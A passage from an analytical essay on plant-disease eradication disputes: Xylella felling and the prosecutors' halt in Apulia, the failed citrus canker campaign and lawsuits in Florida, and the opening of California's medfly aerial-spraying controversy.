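The main carrier in Apulia is the meadow spittlebug, an insect that feeds on xylem sap. Its young live on weeds under the trees. From about May the adults move into the olives, where they pick up the bacterium from infected trees and carry it to others. Chapman, Occhibove and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling plant disease spread and containment*, cite a field experiment in which 98 percent of spittlebugs moved less than 400 metres in two months. A few travel much farther. One flew 5.5 kilometres without stopping in a laboratory test, and others probably ride on vehicles. Nadeau (2015), in Scientific American's *Mistrust of Scientists Is Allowing the Xylella Bacterium to Kill Italy's Olive Trees*, reports that Alexander Purcell, a Californian expert on the bacterium, once watched a spittlebug cling to a car windscreen for miles.

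No treatment cures an infected tree in the open field, and an infected olive looks healthy for about 14 months on average. Felling only sick-looking trees therefore leaves others that will soon spread the disease. For this reason, *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2015/789* (2015) required Italy, wherever eradication was still the aim, to immediately remove every infected plant and every plant of a susceptible species within 100 metres, healthy or not. A circle of that radius covers 3.1 hectares and contains about 285 olive trees at 91 per hectare, the typical density that Chapman and colleagues assume. Florida had applied a similar rule to healthy citrus trees.

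### The emergency plan and the protests at Oria

Growers had noticed withered trees by 2008. Scientific American's *Gridlock over Italy's Olive Tree Deaths Starts to Ease* (2016) reports that one of them, the head of an association of 600 small groves, said local institutions had stonewalled him when he tried to interest them in the problem. The diagnosis itself was quick. According to *Xylella* (Bassi, Morelli and Salamini, 2017), a report for Italy's national academy, the Accademia dei Lincei, people at a conference in 2013 attributed the symptoms to a moth. Maria Saponari, a researcher in Bari, ruled the moth out, and her colleague Giovanni Martelli suggested *Xylella* because he remembered diseased vines in California. Saponari then found the bacterium in ten olive trees and in almonds and oleanders. Italy notified the EU on 21 October 2013, and Apulia adopted emergency measures eight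 days later.

Large-scale felling took much longer to arrange. In early 2015 the government declared a state of emergency and put Giuseppe Silletti, a general in the forestry corps, in charge. He first planned a two-kilometre-wide buffer zone across the whole peninsula, including a one-kilometre strip where his men would remove all infected trees. They began felling in April. In May the EU decision widened the buffer zone to ten kilometres and added the 100-metre rule.

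The town of Oria, in the province of Brindisi, lay near the northern edge of the outbreak and became the centre of the protests. At five in the morning on 7 July 2015, foresters arrived with chainsaws and more than 30 riot police and cut down over 40 olive trees. According to Nadeau, they had not warned the owners or the mayor. Environmentalists chained themselves to other trees. Some growers began pruning or burning branches with symptoms before inspectors could see them, so the raids probably made the disease harder to find.

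Growers also went to court, and judges stopped felling and spraying on individual plots. An administrative court in Rome suspended orders to fell healthy trees in Brindisi province and in January 2016 asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the 100-metre rule was valid. Meanwhile, on 11 December 2015, the Commission opened an infringement procedure, the formal process against a member state that breaks EU law, because Italy was acting too slowly.

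### The prosecutors' order

The criminal inquiry began long before the felling. Abbott (2015), in *Italian scientists vilified in wake of olive-tree deaths*, traces it to April 2014, when several people told police they suspected scientists of bringing the bacterium from California for a training course in Bari in 2010. In May 2015 police confiscated computers and documents from research institutes.

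On 18 December 2015 the prosecutors seized all the olive trees due for felling, and a judge confirmed the order ten days later. The order also stopped insecticide spraying. The suspected offences included negligently spreading a plant disease, giving officials false information and disfiguring natural beauty. Scientific American's *Italian Scientists under Investigation after Olive-Tree Deaths* (2015) describes the ten suspects as nine scientists and the official in charge of containment. The magazine's May 2016 report lists five scientists and five public officials. The later count fits better with coverage by the Italian news agency ANSA, which mentions researchers, regional officials and Silletti.

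Silletti resigned the same month, saying that people had blocked his plan at every step. The local authorities then stopped the felling and most of their monitoring. For most of 2016, Italian laboratories processed almost no samples, according to Nature News's *Italy rebuked for failure to prevent olive-tree tragedy* (2017). The loss of monitoring may have done more harm than the seizure, because the authorities had to find infected trees before they could fell them.

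### The reasons for doubt, and the answers

The prosecutors argued that scientists understood too little about the disease to justify the felling. Many growers agreed, and test results from Oria seemed to support them. Inspectors there examined 918 trees, of which 234 looked sick. Only 47 of the sick trees tested positive for *Xylella*, as did five that looked healthy. Since about four out of five sick trees tested negative for the bacterium, growers could reasonably ask what was killing those trees and why the state should destroy healthy ones because of *Xylella*.

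Bassi and colleagues answer that a second round of sampling found the bacterium in every tree with symptoms, but this does not explain why 80 percent of such trees at Oria tested negative in the first round. Leaf samples can miss the bacterium in an infected tree, though in the regional data used by Chapman and colleagues only 35 percent of sampled trees with symptoms tested negative. Either the first samples were poor or some of the trees had other damage and caught the bacterium later. The growers' doubts were reasonable in the summer of 2015, but the second round removed much of the basis for them.

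Critics also pointed out that only 2 percent of all samples taken by April 2014 had tested positive. This argument was weaker, because surveyors had sampled across the region to find the limits of the outbreak, so most samples came from healthy trees. Every tree with symptoms in that survey carried the bacterium.

The critics' best scientific argument was that a microbe may be present in dying trees without having killed them. To show that it causes the disease, researchers isolate it, infect healthy plants with a pure culture and see whether the same disease develops, a test known as Koch's postulates. When the prosecutors acted, nobody had published such a result for olives and the Apulian strain. The experiment is slow because infected trees take a long time to show symptoms. The Bari scientists eventually reproduced the disease, and in March 2016 the European Food Safety Authority published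 reports that supported their conclusion. Italy later told the Court of Justice that the uncertainty had ended only then.

Some researchers in Lecce preferred other explanations for the disease, such as fungi, herbicides, polluted groundwater or poor pruning. But citrus trees and vines in the same area, both sensitive to pollutants, stayed healthy, and well-tended groves fell sick along with neglected ones. A laboratory in Lecce also sequenced the bacterium and got the same result as its rivals in Bari.

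The academy's report is not wholly independent, because the academy took up the matter after a letter from Martelli, who was a member and one of the discoverers. But the infection experiments and the sequences from Lecce also support the report's main conclusion, so it does not depend on his authority.

The theory about the training course had less support. The course had used a different strain, and no known laboratory collection holds a genetic match for the Apulian strain. The closest match is from Costa Rica, which exports ornamental plants to Europe. The theory also conflicted with the other ground for the halt. If the scientists had caused the epidemic by releasing *Xylella*, then *Xylella* was killing the trees and there was good reason to remove it.

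The objectors were right about several practical matters. Bassi and colleagues were surprised that nobody had run simple field experiments on pruning, weedkillers or irrigation, and they criticised the official plans for offering little local evidence that the measures would work. The critics also noted that felling had not eradicated the disease in the Americas, and Purcell, who believed that *Xylella* was killing the trees, doubted that felling alone would succeed in Apulia. The region's 2016 plan let owners of infected monumental trees prune them hard and cover them with insect netting. It also exempted olive trees from the removal of healthy plants within 100 metres while the Court of Justice considered the rule. These concessions, probably a response to the dispute, spared some ancient trees for a time.

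### The rulings and the dismissal

The Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the 100-metre rule on 9 June 2016. According to its press release, *La Commission peut obliger les États membres à enlever tous les végétaux* (2016), the evidence available in 2015 showed a significant correlation between *Xylella* and the disease but did not prove that *Xylella* caused it. That was enough under the precautionary principle, which permits protective measures before a risk is certain. The judges considered the rule proportionate because milder measures in 2014 had failed and because the Commission did not impose it where eradication was no longer possible. They added that the Commission would have to change the rule if new evidence made it unnecessary, and that owners might be entitled to compensation.

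The prosecutors and the Court thus took opposite views on who should bear the risk while the science was incomplete. A felled thousand-year-old tree cannot be replaced, which is a strong reason to wait for proof. But spittlebugs start to spread the bacterium again each spring, so even a three- or four-month delay starting in December can allow another season of spread.

The prosecutors lifted their order on 25 July 2016 and released 2,223 trees. According to ANSA, they explained that the state of emergency was over and the trees were no longer at risk. The Commission sent Italy a second formal letter the same month and sued it in 2018.

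The *Judgment of the Court (Fifth Chamber) of 5 September 2019* found that Italy had broken two obligations. Of the 886 infected plants inspectors had found in a 20-kilometre strip at the northern edge of the infected zone, 191 were still standing in September 2017, more than a year after the prosecutors' order had ended. Italy had also finished its annual survey in May, after the insects had begun to fly. The Commission complained that officials took about eight weeks to issue and deliver a felling order, largely because they had to trace the owners, many of whom had died or moved away. The judges said Italy could have adopted faster emergency procedures, as it had in 2015.

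The Court rejected the Commission's broader claim that the spread of the disease proved a general failure by Italy. The bacterium might have spread at least partly for other reasons, and the Commission had to prove each breach separately.

The criminal case ended on similar grounds. Granitto's *Charges Dropped Against Scientists in Lecce Xylella Case* reports that the prosecutors asked for the dismissal. Italian law required them to show, with a very high degree of probability, that correct conduct would have prevented the epidemic, and they could not rule out that the disease would have spread anyway. They still accused the suspects of "irregularity, carelessness, and misconduct", including late reports to the authorities and badly managed test fields. The judge added that the prospect of research money had influenced the scientists' approach, and part of the file went to prosecutors in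 Bari. No trial tested these criticisms, though they may have some merit.

### Whether the halt closed the window

The prosecutors had to ask whether the disease would have been stopped if the scientists had acted better. The same test applies to the prosecutors' own order, which means asking whether the disease would have been stopped without it. The table compares the known extent of the outbreak with what the EU required at each stage.

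| Date | Known extent | EU requirement |
|---|---|---|
| October 2013 | About 8,000 hectares around Gallipoli | Eradicate or, if impossible, limit the spread |
| December 2014 | Almost three times as much | Remove all infected plants |
| May 2015 | Widely established in Lecce province | Containment allowed in Lecce province, eradication elsewhere |
| February 2016 | Outbreaks in many municipalities of Brindisi and Taranto provinces | Unchanged |
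| May 2016 | Nearly 200,000 hectares | Containment allowed in parts of Brindisi and Taranto as well |

The hectare figures measure different things. The last one probably covers the whole invaded zone, including groves that were still healthy. Much of the apparent growth in 2014 must also have come from better searching. If the edge of the invaded zone had advanced at a constant speed since 2008, the area would have grown by only about 50 percent between October 2013 and December 2014.

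Eradication was probably infeasible from the start. At 91 trees per hectare, 8,000 hectares of groves hold more than 700,000 olive trees, and the bacterium also infects oleander, lavender and many other plants. Chapman and colleagues estimate that it arrived in about 2003 (range 2000 to 2009), ten years before anyone identified it. Bassi and colleagues write that it might still have been possible to confine the disease in spring 2014, when infected trees were relatively few. The authorities did not begin felling until a year later.

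The EU decision of 18 May 2015 is the clearest evidence that the prosecutors did not cause the failure in Lecce province. It states that eradication was no longer possible in parts of the province, and it lets the authorities contain the disease there instead. The region had reached much the same view by the end of 2014, when its guidelines made felling optional in most of the infected area. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the 2019 judgment, *L'Italie a manqué à l'obligation lui incombant* (2019), misleadingly dates the change from eradication to containment to 2016, which would place it during the halt. The 2016 decision only extended containment to more territory.

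The halt contributed little even to that extension. The Commission based it on outbreaks that Italy reported up to February 2016 and on a November 2015 audit, which found that inspectors were surveying the area around Lecce province "only to a very limited extent". Since new infections take months to detect, nearly all of those outbreaks must have begun before the prosecutors acted. The earlier protests and lawsuits may have contributed to the outbreaks.

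The remaining question is how much ground the halt cost in the north. Kottelenberg, Hemerik and colleagues (2021), in *Shape and rate of movement of the invasion front of Xylella fastidiosa*, estimated the speed of the disease from nearly 300,000 test results. They assumed that the proportion of infected trees, p, falls with distance from Gallipoli along an S-shaped curve that moves outward at a constant speed:

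p = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x − x₅₀ − ct)))

Here x is the distance from Gallipoli in kilometres, t is the number of years since 2013, r sets the steepness of the curve, x₅₀ is the distance at which half the trees would be infected in 2013, and c is the speed of spread. The best fit for c was 10 kilometres a year, with a range of 7.5 to 12.5. This estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the outbreak started at Gallipoli. Other starting points gave 14 to 17 kilometres a year.

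Chapman and colleagues estimated how much felling slowed the disease by simulating the outbreak on a grid of 200-metre squares, in which trees catch the disease, develop symptoms and dry out. Simulated inspectors visit the places that real inspectors visited and fell every tree in a square where they find the bacterium. The team ran the model 500,000 times with different assumptions and kept the 100 runs that best matched the real survey results and satellite estimates of dead trees. They then repeated those runs without felling. In the simulations, the disease advanced 5.7 kilometres a year between 2013 and 2020 with felling and 7.2 without it.

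The halt and the suspended monitoring together delayed control by roughly one insect season. By these estimates, the disease advanced between 6 and 10 kilometres in that time, but prompt felling would have prevented only about 1.5 kilometres of the advance. Even that figure may be too high, because most of the benefit in the model came from a single year in which the simulated inspectors found and felled an unrealistic number of trees. The 2,223 seized olive trees were also a very small part of the outbreak. At the usual density, they would fill about 24 hectares.

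Felling achieves little in these models because a few insects travel far. White, Bullock and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the spread and control of Xylella fastidiosa in the early stages*, simulated a control zone in which inspectors find and remove every infected tree. When the zone was narrow, the disease jumped over it, and places beyond were almost as likely to become infected as with no control. Silletti's original two-kilometre buffer zone therefore had little chance of working, even if every grower had consented. White and colleagues chose their figures for long jumps largely by eye, but Chapman and colleagues later estimated an average long jump of about six kilometres, which supports the same conclusion.

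There is some evidence that the delays did more harm than the models imply. In 2018 EU auditors reported that over 90 percent of the infections found in the 2016 survey were close to trees that inspectors had identified in 2015 and the authorities had removed late. At Oria, where protesters saved many trees in 2015, trees all around the town were dying two years later. Prompt felling might have prevented some of these infections. But infected trees usually have infected neighbours whether or not anyone fells them, and some of those neighbours had probably caught the disease before the first tests. The delays of 2015 and 2016 probably shortened the lives of groves around Oria and elsewhere on the northern edge by a few years, but the disease would have moved north even without them.

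### The disease since 2020

*A Decade after the Outbreak of Xylella fastidiosa subsp. pauca in Apulia*, a 2024 literature review, reports that the disease has spread more than 100 kilometres and killed about four million olive trees. In October 2025, Chapman and colleagues wrote that the disease was still spreading and that stopping it would require stronger measures, including a wide, closely inspected buffer zone that might be too expensive to maintain.

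In 2020 an EU regulation replaced the 2015 decision. It cut the radius around an infected plant from 100 metres to 50 but kept the basic approach. In the southern part of the infected zone, growers live with the disease. Along the zone's northern edge, the authorities must remove infected plants and test the susceptible plants around them. In the buffer zone beyond that edge, they must still fell the susceptible plants around an infected one, even if they are healthy. The Commission revised the list of zones under containment in May 2024. Scientists in Apulia have identified two olive varieties that tolerate the bacterium relatively well, and in 2017 the Commission proposed allowing growers to replace dead trees with them.

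## Citrus canker in Florida

Citrus canker is a bacterial disease from Asia that scars the fruit, leaves and stems of citrus trees and makes the fruit drop early. Infected fruit is safe to eat. In 1995 inspectors found the disease in gardens near Miami International Airport, and Florida spent the next ten years trying to eradicate it. According to the Florida Department of Agriculture and Consumer Services' *Comprehensive Report on Citrus Canker in Florida* (2012), crews destroyed about 16.5 million trees and nursery plants, some 850,000 of them in private gardens. Homeowners and local governments sued, and judges halted much of the cutting in gardens between 2000 and 2004. Hurricanes then carried the bacterium across the state's commercial groves, and the programme ended in January 2006.

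Growers blamed the failed eradication on the lawsuits, officials on the storms, and homeowners on the programme itself. The lawsuits probably mattered more than the prosecutions over squirrels and olive trees in Italy, because canker was still largely confined to south Florida when the main court battles began. But the eradication was already in trouble by then, mostly for reasons that had little to do with the courts.

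### The outbreak near the airport

Wind-driven rain carries the bacterium from tree to tree, and people spread it on tools, machinery and young plants. The first marks can appear within two weeks, but the appeal judge Warner (2003) notes in *Florida Dept. of Agriculture and Consumer Services v. Haire* that they are easiest to see about 107 days after infection. By then the tree may have infected others.

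Florida had fought canker before. The National Research Council's *Strategic Planning for the Florida Citrus Industry* (2010) describes a first campaign that succeeded in 1933 and a second, around Tampa Bay, that officials declared successful in 1994. In the second, crews destroyed every citrus tree within 125 feet (38 metres) of an infected one, a distance based on research in Argentina. The state used the same distance in Miami.

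It did not work there. The programme had too few people and vehicles, and for the first year crews could cut exposed trees back to bare branches instead of removing them. The quarantine area soon reached 361 square miles. In 1997 canker also reappeared on the west coast, and genetic tests matched it to the outbreak of the 1980s, so the second eradication had failed without anyone noticing. Homeowners sued, a judge stopped removals, and in early 1998 the state suspended the cutting of healthy trees for about a year. During that time the disease spread quickly, and inspectors found it at new sites in south-west Florida.

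### The 1,900-foot rule

The state had meanwhile asked Tim Gottwald, a plant pathologist at the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), to measure how far canker travels in a city. His team followed more than 19,000 trees at four sites in south Florida and measured the distance from diseased trees to new infections. Only 30 to 41 percent of the new infections lay within 125 feet of a diseased tree. About twenty scientists and others then met in Orlando and concluded that capturing 95 percent would take a radius of 1,900 feet (580 metres), nearly six times the radius that the EU later imposed for olive trees in Apulia. Even this distance was a compromise, because some infections had travelled as far as eleven miles. A state task force unanimously recommended the 1,900-foot radius in March 1999.

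Increasing the radius from 125 feet to 1,900 feet expanded the area around each diseased tree from just over one acre to about 260 acres. Hundreds of households could now lose healthy trees because of one diseased tree.

Opponents called the study junk science. At a ten-day hearing in 2002, their two experts, one in econometrics and one in geostatistics, criticised Gottwald's methods. Neither had training in plant disease, and the opponents proposed no other distance. Later work might have given them a better case. *Optimising and Communicating Options for the Control of Invasive Plant Disease* (Cunniffe, Stutt and colleagues, 2015) reports that a good deal of infection was entering the Miami study sites from outside, so some of the new cases may not have come from the diseased trees that Gottwald's team had mapped.

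Cunniffe and colleagues, who included Gottwald, also simulated a small, isolated outbreak among 2,000 garden trees in a square two kilometres on each side. Two trees were initially infected, inspectors came every 90 days, and crews cut down trees 60 days after each detection. The best cutting radius was 159 metres, or about 520 feet, and in half the simulations 132 trees or fewer were lost. A single 1,900-foot circle at the centre of that square would take in more than 500 trees. The 1,900-foot rule may therefore have destroyed several times more trees than necessary in a fresh outbreak. However, the team assumed slightly slower spread than earlier studies had estimated from the Miami data, and the best radius grew when they gave more weight to the risk of canker escaping to other areas. The simulation also does not show that a smaller circle would have worked in Miami, where the disease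 was already widespread.

Another objection was that canker did little harm except through trade rules. Florida Trend quotes a University of Florida scientist who thought that, without quarantine laws, the disease would not greatly affect fruit sales. About 90 percent of the state's oranges were made into juice, so blemishes hardly mattered for them. But canker also reduces the harvest, and while the quarantine laws existed, growers of fresh fruit risked losing their markets whether or not the laws made sense.

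### The court orders

The Department of Agriculture first adopted the 1,900-foot distance through an emergency rule. Broward County, which includes Fort Lauderdale, sued with several cities and homeowners, and Judge Leonard Fleet issued the first of several orders against the programme.

| Order | What it stopped | Main ground | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2000, Broward | Cutting healthy trees near infected ones | The department had not followed the procedure for making rules | Appeal court reversed it in June 2001 |
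| 2001, Miami-Dade | Entering any residential property, except to remove known infected trees with the owner's written consent | The department had no search warrants | Appeal court reversed it in July 2001 |
| May 2002, Broward | Cutting healthy trees under the new law, and entry under county-wide warrants | Search, due process, payment and weak science | Appeal court reversed most of it in January 2003 |
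| August 2003, south-east Florida | Cutting healthy trees | An appeal was pending | Appeal court lifted it in February 2004 |

The 2001 appeals left the main issues unsettled. According to the Florida Senate's *Review of Programs Pertaining to the Interception and Eradication of Agricultural Pests* (2001), one appeals court held that Miami-Dade County and the city of North Miami had no standing to sue over their residents' right to be free from searches. Within weeks, 18 homeowners in Broward filed their own case.

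In 2002 the legislature wrote the 1,900-foot distance into law, which removed the procedural objection. The same law let the department seek one search warrant for a whole county, valid for up to six months. Fleet struck the law down that May, writing that it put people's rights at the mercy of "a whim of royalty". He later refused a request for 69 warrants to destroy trees with visible canker, although the department had attached laboratory reports for each property, so the litigation protected some trees known to be diseased as well as healthy ones.

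*The Legal Basis for Regulatory Control of Invasive Citrus Pests in Florida* (Adams, Keenan and colleagues, 2007) counts two gaps of 18 months each in the cutting of healthy garden trees between 2000 and 2004. The court orders that stopped the cutting lasted only about 22 months in total. The most likely explanation is that cutting did not restart as soon as an appeal succeeded, because the losing side could ask for a rehearing and the department still had to get into the gardens. In October 2001, four months after the first injunction ended, the Florida Senate still described a growing backlog.

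### Search, due process and payment

**Search.** The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches and requires a warrant to describe the place that officers will enter. The department argued that inspecting a garden was a trivial intrusion, and that canker was in any case an emergency that left no time for a warrant. Warner rejected both arguments. A back garden generally has the same protection as the house, she held, and trees do not run away. The department also often left infected trees standing for days, weeks or months after finding them, which was ample time to see a judge. She called a warrant for a whole county "patently unconstitutional", and the state did not appeal on that point. (Adams and colleagues state that the courts upheld area-wide warrants, but the opinions hold the opposite.)

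Despite the victory, the department could still inspect whole neighbourhoods if it obtained warrants. A single application could cover many properties if it listed each one, a location within 1,900 feet of an infected tree was reason enough to search, and a judge could sign electronically. Italian trappers had no comparable way into the closed gardens that sheltered grey squirrels. American investigators have since sought court orders to enter large numbers of private computers.

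Homeowners argued that the law was an unreasonable use of state power and that due process entitled them to a hearing before the crews arrived. *Haire v. Florida Department of Agriculture and Consumer Services*, the Florida Supreme Court decision written by Pariente (2004) and issued on 12 February 2004, rejected both arguments and upheld the statute. The court held that the legislature could choose between competing scientific opinions and that judges should not retry the question. An owner had ten days to ask an appeal court to stop the cutting, but could argue only that there was no infected tree or that it stood more than 1,900 feet away. The court found this sufficient because canker can travel far on the wind. In an earlier case, it had required a hearing before the state destroyed trees to control a root worm, which moved about 36 feet a year.

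The homeowners lost the case but won on the principle of payment. Under a 1957 precedent, Florida may destroy property without payment only within the narrowest limits of necessity. If it pays, the law need only bear a reasonable relation to its purpose. The state defended the 1,900-foot rule under the second, easier test, so it had to accept that it owed owners the full value of their healthy trees. Pariente held that the statutory payments of $55 or $100 a tree were a minimum and that courts would decide any further amount. The state conceded at the hearing that a shortage of funds would not release it from the debt.

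### Why the eradication failed

Eradication had some chance of success in 1995. *Phylogenomic analysis of 343 Xanthomonas citri pv. citri strains unravels introduction history* notes that Australia and South Africa eradicated the disease. Florida also cleared some smaller outbreaks after it adopted the larger circle. At Sun City, south of Tampa, inspectors found 57 infected trees in November 1999. Crews removed about 2,000 garden trees from 1,065 properties, and the state lifted the quarantine in February 2002.

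Canker was much harder to eradicate in Miami. Over the whole programme, 38 percent of the garden trees that crews destroyed in Miami-Dade County had visible canker, compared with 2 percent in Orange County, around Orlando. In simulations by Cunniffe and colleagues that started with 2.5 percent of trees infected, eliminating the disease required removing about 80 percent of trees, even with the best cutting radius. Florida spent more than three years cutting circles too small to reach most new infections before it adopted an adequate distance. Money was also slow to arrive. The programme cost $10 million in 1996, $50 million in 1999 and $145 million in 2000.

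The 2000 injunction came just as the state finally had both the money and a workable rule. The department estimated that 80,000 trees were waiting for removal in November 2000 and nearly 200,000 less than a year later. This increase exaggerates the growth of the disease, because one new infected tree can add hundreds of healthy ones to the list. A department spokesman was still giving the figure of 200,000 in May 2002, when the Los Angeles Times' *In Florida's War Against Canker, Judge Squashes Seeds of Tyranny* reported Fleet's ruling, so either the growth had slowed or the count was out of date. But infection clearly built up in gardens that the crews could not clear, and canker had by then reached Palm Beach County.

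Crews had cut nearly 600,000 garden trees by May 2002, an average of about 7,500 a month since the outbreak began. At that rate they could have cleared the November 2000 backlog in about 11 months, leaving more than two years before the hurricanes to find the trees they had missed. The injunctions may well have deprived the programme of its best chance to eradicate canker.

Lawsuits and public opposition only partly explain why the eradication failed. *Storms spread disease too far, state concludes* (Long, Caputo and Driscoll, 2006) quotes a grower who said that Florida had been within weeks of eradicating canker when the lawsuits interfered. The department's records make that hard to believe. Between January and August 2004, inspectors found new infections in at least four counties outside the Miami area. In De Soto County, in the central citrus belt, grove owners cooperated with the crews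 from the first discovery in 2001, and no injunction protected their trees. Inspectors still found 57 infected trees there in February 2003, 63 in April, 164 in July and 215 in October. The programme could not clear willing owners' groves in three years, so it would probably have struggled in Miami's gardens even without lawsuits.

Adams and colleagues write that the four storms that crossed Florida in 2004 spread canker from the garden trees that the injunctions had protected. That is probably true of many infections, but infected groves lay closer than those gardens did to some of the places that suffered most, and nobody can now say how much of the damage started in gardens. Crews destroyed six diseased trees on the border of De Soto and Highlands counties on 12 August 2004, the day before Hurricane Charley came ashore. That October, inspectors found 11,000 infected trees in one grove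 in Charlotte County, near the De Soto line, and attributed the spread to Charley.

The storms left 80,000 acres of groves to clear. Crews removed 120,000 trees a week, but 32,000 acres were still standing when Hurricane Wilma struck in October 2005. The USDA then estimated that the 1,900-foot rule would require destroying another 168,000 to 220,000 acres, up to a quarter of the state's citrus.

The industry then changed its mind. Christensen (2006), in *Citrus industry felt the squeeze*, argues that growers, not the hurricanes, ended the programme. Some pressed officials to stop once crews were heading for their own groves, and the USDA said it could no longer promise them compensation. The homeowners' lawyer, Robert Gilbert, saw this as hypocrisy. That is only partly fair, because growers had already lost millions of trees and had supported the programme through the clearances of 2004 and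 2005.

The programme could not have succeeded even with the growers' continued support, although their withdrawal affected when it ended. The groves cleared during the programme held about 129 trees an acre, so the new areas contained between 22 and 28 million trees. At 120,000 trees a week, crews would have needed three and a half to four and a half years to remove them, while the disease kept spreading and each summer brought a new hurricane season. State officials put the cost at $1.7 billion, more than the $1.2 billion value of a year's crop. The USDA withdrew its money in January 2006, and the legislature later repealed the 1,900-foot rule.

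The lawsuits and the storms are therefore largely compatible explanations. Citrus canker spreads in wind and rain, and a long eradication campaign in Florida is likely to be hit by a hurricane eventually, so each year of delay raised the risk. Without the injunctions, fewer trees would have been infected when the 2004 storms hit, and the storms might have done much less damage. Some trees would probably still have been infected, given what was happening in De Soto County. The lawsuits probably made eradication unlikely, though the state's weak start had already put it in doubt.

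Canker has remained in Florida since, and growers now use practices that limit the damage. By 2010 the USDA had relaxed its restrictions on fresh fruit after concluding that commercial fruit was not an important means of spread. This partly supports the critics who had blamed trade rules for much of the harm.

### Paying for the trees

At first the state offered homeowners a $100 Walmart gift card for garden goods other than citrus, and only for the first tree. The legislature did not authorise cash for additional trees until 2001, six years into the programme. It set the payment at $100 per tree and later cut it to $55 for a time. Schneider reports in the Associated Press story *Owners to get $42 million for citrus trees Florida destroyed* that when owners resisted, officials threatened them with arrest or obtained warrants.

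Gilbert and other lawyers brought class actions in five counties over about 577,000 healthy trees. The first went to trial in Broward in 2008. LexisNexis' *In RE Citrus Canker Litigation* records a class of more than 58,000 owners who had lost 133,720 trees, and an award of $11.5 million. The owners had hoped for around $50 million. The Christian Science Monitor's *Florida to pay $11.5 million for cutting citrus trees* reported that the award came to about $34 more per tree than the state had already paid. The ABA Journal suggests that a state expert may have swayed the jury by testifying that canker or another disease would have killed the trees eventually. Juries in later cases were more generous.

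| County | Jury's award per tree | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Broward | $86 (2008) | State budget provided $22 million in 2018 |
| Palm Beach | $210 (2011) | State budget provided $30 million in 2018 |
| Lee | $289 (2014) | Judge ordered immediate payment in 2018 |
| Orange | $344 (2014) | Over $42 million, about $700 a tree with interest and fees, due in 2022 |
| Miami-Dade | – | Case still pending in June 2022 |

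Homeowners who won in court still had to wait for the money. In 2012 an appeal court ruled that they must ask the legislature for it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Homeowners lose round against Florida in citrus canker fight*. The legislature approved more than $37 million for Broward and Lee in 2017, but Governor Rick Scott vetoed it. A year later he accepted the payments for Broward and Palm Beach, a reversal that WUSF's *Thousands Of Florida Homeowners Will Be Paid For Lost Trees* (2018) called surprising. The delay increased the debt in Broward from about $4.4 million beyond the earlier payments to $22 million. More than half of the garden trees that the state destroyed were in Miami-Dade, where the case was still unresolved according to WFSU (2022).

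Paying owners fairly from the start would have been affordable. Payments at the Palm Beach figure of $210 a tree would have cost about $121 million for all 577,000 trees, less than the programme spent in 2000 alone. Fair payment would probably have won over many owners. One plaintiff in Lee County told WGCU (2017) that she and her neighbours understood the need to control the disease and "did not fight that", only the compensation. When the state announced cash payments in 2001, its helpline took more than 1,100 calls about them in two months.

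Money would not have satisfied every opponent. John and Patricia Haire, the Fort Lauderdale couple named in the main case, had ten healthy trees, some of them planted by their children. Patricia Haire was willing to risk arrest to keep inspectors out, and worried more about years of trespassing than about losing the trees. A fellow plaintiff said his concern had shifted from his grapefruit trees to the Bill of Rights. Counties and cities, which had money for lawyers, were also fighting over how far the state's powers went.

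Better procedure might have saved more time than better payment. The November 2000 injunction was based on how the department had adopted its rule, and the 2001 Miami-Dade order and part of the May 2002 ruling concerned warrants. If the state had properly adopted a rule in 1999 and applied for warrants that listed each address, it would have removed several of the grounds on which judges stopped the work, and full payment would have removed another.

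## Aerial spraying against insects in California

In two Californian disputes, residents objected to chemicals sprayed over whole towns from the air, whereas many Florida homeowners fought to keep crews out of their gardens. Opposition delayed aerial spraying against the Mediterranean fruit fly by seven months in 1980 and 1981, and the state then eradicated the fly at several times the earlier cost. In 2008, court rulings ended aerial spraying against the light brown apple moth, which did much less damage than officials had predicted.

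### Ground treatment in Santa Clara County

The Mediterranean fruit fly, or medfly, lays its eggs in fruit, and the maggots eat the flesh. On 5 June 1980 traps caught one medfly in Los Angeles and two in Santa Clara County, south of San Francisco. Roe's *A Case Study of the 1980/82 Medfly Controversy in California*, which draws on participants' later recollections, reports that local officials sent the Los Angeles fly to the state laboratory at once but posted the Santa Clara flies by third-class mail, so they took 12 days to arrive. The state agriculture department was also slow to respond. Its main entomologist on the project later said that the staff had not realised what two flies meant in a county with so few traps.

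State and federal agencies treated both outbreaks from the ground. Crews stripped fruit from garden trees, sprayed insecticide around places where they had found flies, and released millions of male medflies sterilised with radiation. A wild female that mates with a sterile male lays eggs that do not hatch. In Los Angeles the programme covered 489 square miles and had succeeded by mid-December. In Santa Clara County the infested area kept growing, and in late November USDA officials concluded that only aerial spraying would work. Helicopters would drop malathion, an insecticide, mixed with a bait that attracts adult flies.

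The agencies announced the aerial spraying plan on 3 December. Within a week four city councils and the county's governing board had voted to prohibit the spraying. Doctors and Stanford pharmacologists opposed it on health grounds. The project's scientific advisers were divided, and one, from the USDA's own research service, wanted proof that the ground programme had failed before anyone sprayed from the air. The state agreed to wait and to intensify the ground programme.

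The decision looked sensible for several months. In early 1981 Santa Clara County, the town of Los Gatos and an environmental group asked the US Supreme Court to let them support California in a case against Texas, which had announced a ban on untreated Californian produce. Their filing, Citizens for Better Environment's *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amici Curiae*, stated that more than 3,000 traps had caught only 17 wild flies in four months. In an attached sworn statement, the entomologist Kenneth Hagen said the traps had caught none since 22 January. He expected a few more in spring but thought they would not justify aerial spraying.

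The traps could not catch medflies that were spending the winter in the soil as pupae, the stage between maggot and adult. Scientists on both sides had assumed that the insects could not survive a northern Californian winter. The Los Angeles Times' *Fly Fight Avoids the Old Traps* (1989) reports that the USDA later called this assumption a "scientific misjudgment" that made the 1981 outbreak worse. Technicians also had trouble telling wild flies from the sterile ones that filled the traps. The head of quality control was told to test a tenth of the sterile flies for fertility, but an average of 68 million arrived each day, and she calculated that the task would take one technician 262 years. Some officials later blamed the new outbreak on a batch from Peru that may have been fertile.

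### The governor's reversal

Crews found maggots again on 23 June 1981. On 7 July the scientific advisers recommended aerial spraying, and the next day Governor Jerry Brown refused to allow it. He said he would not impose it on so many unwilling residents and promised a much larger ground campaign. US Secretary of Agriculture John Block threatened to quarantine all the state's fruit. On 10 July Brown reversed his decision, explaining that a quarantine would force growers to fumigate their produce, which would endanger the workers who did it.

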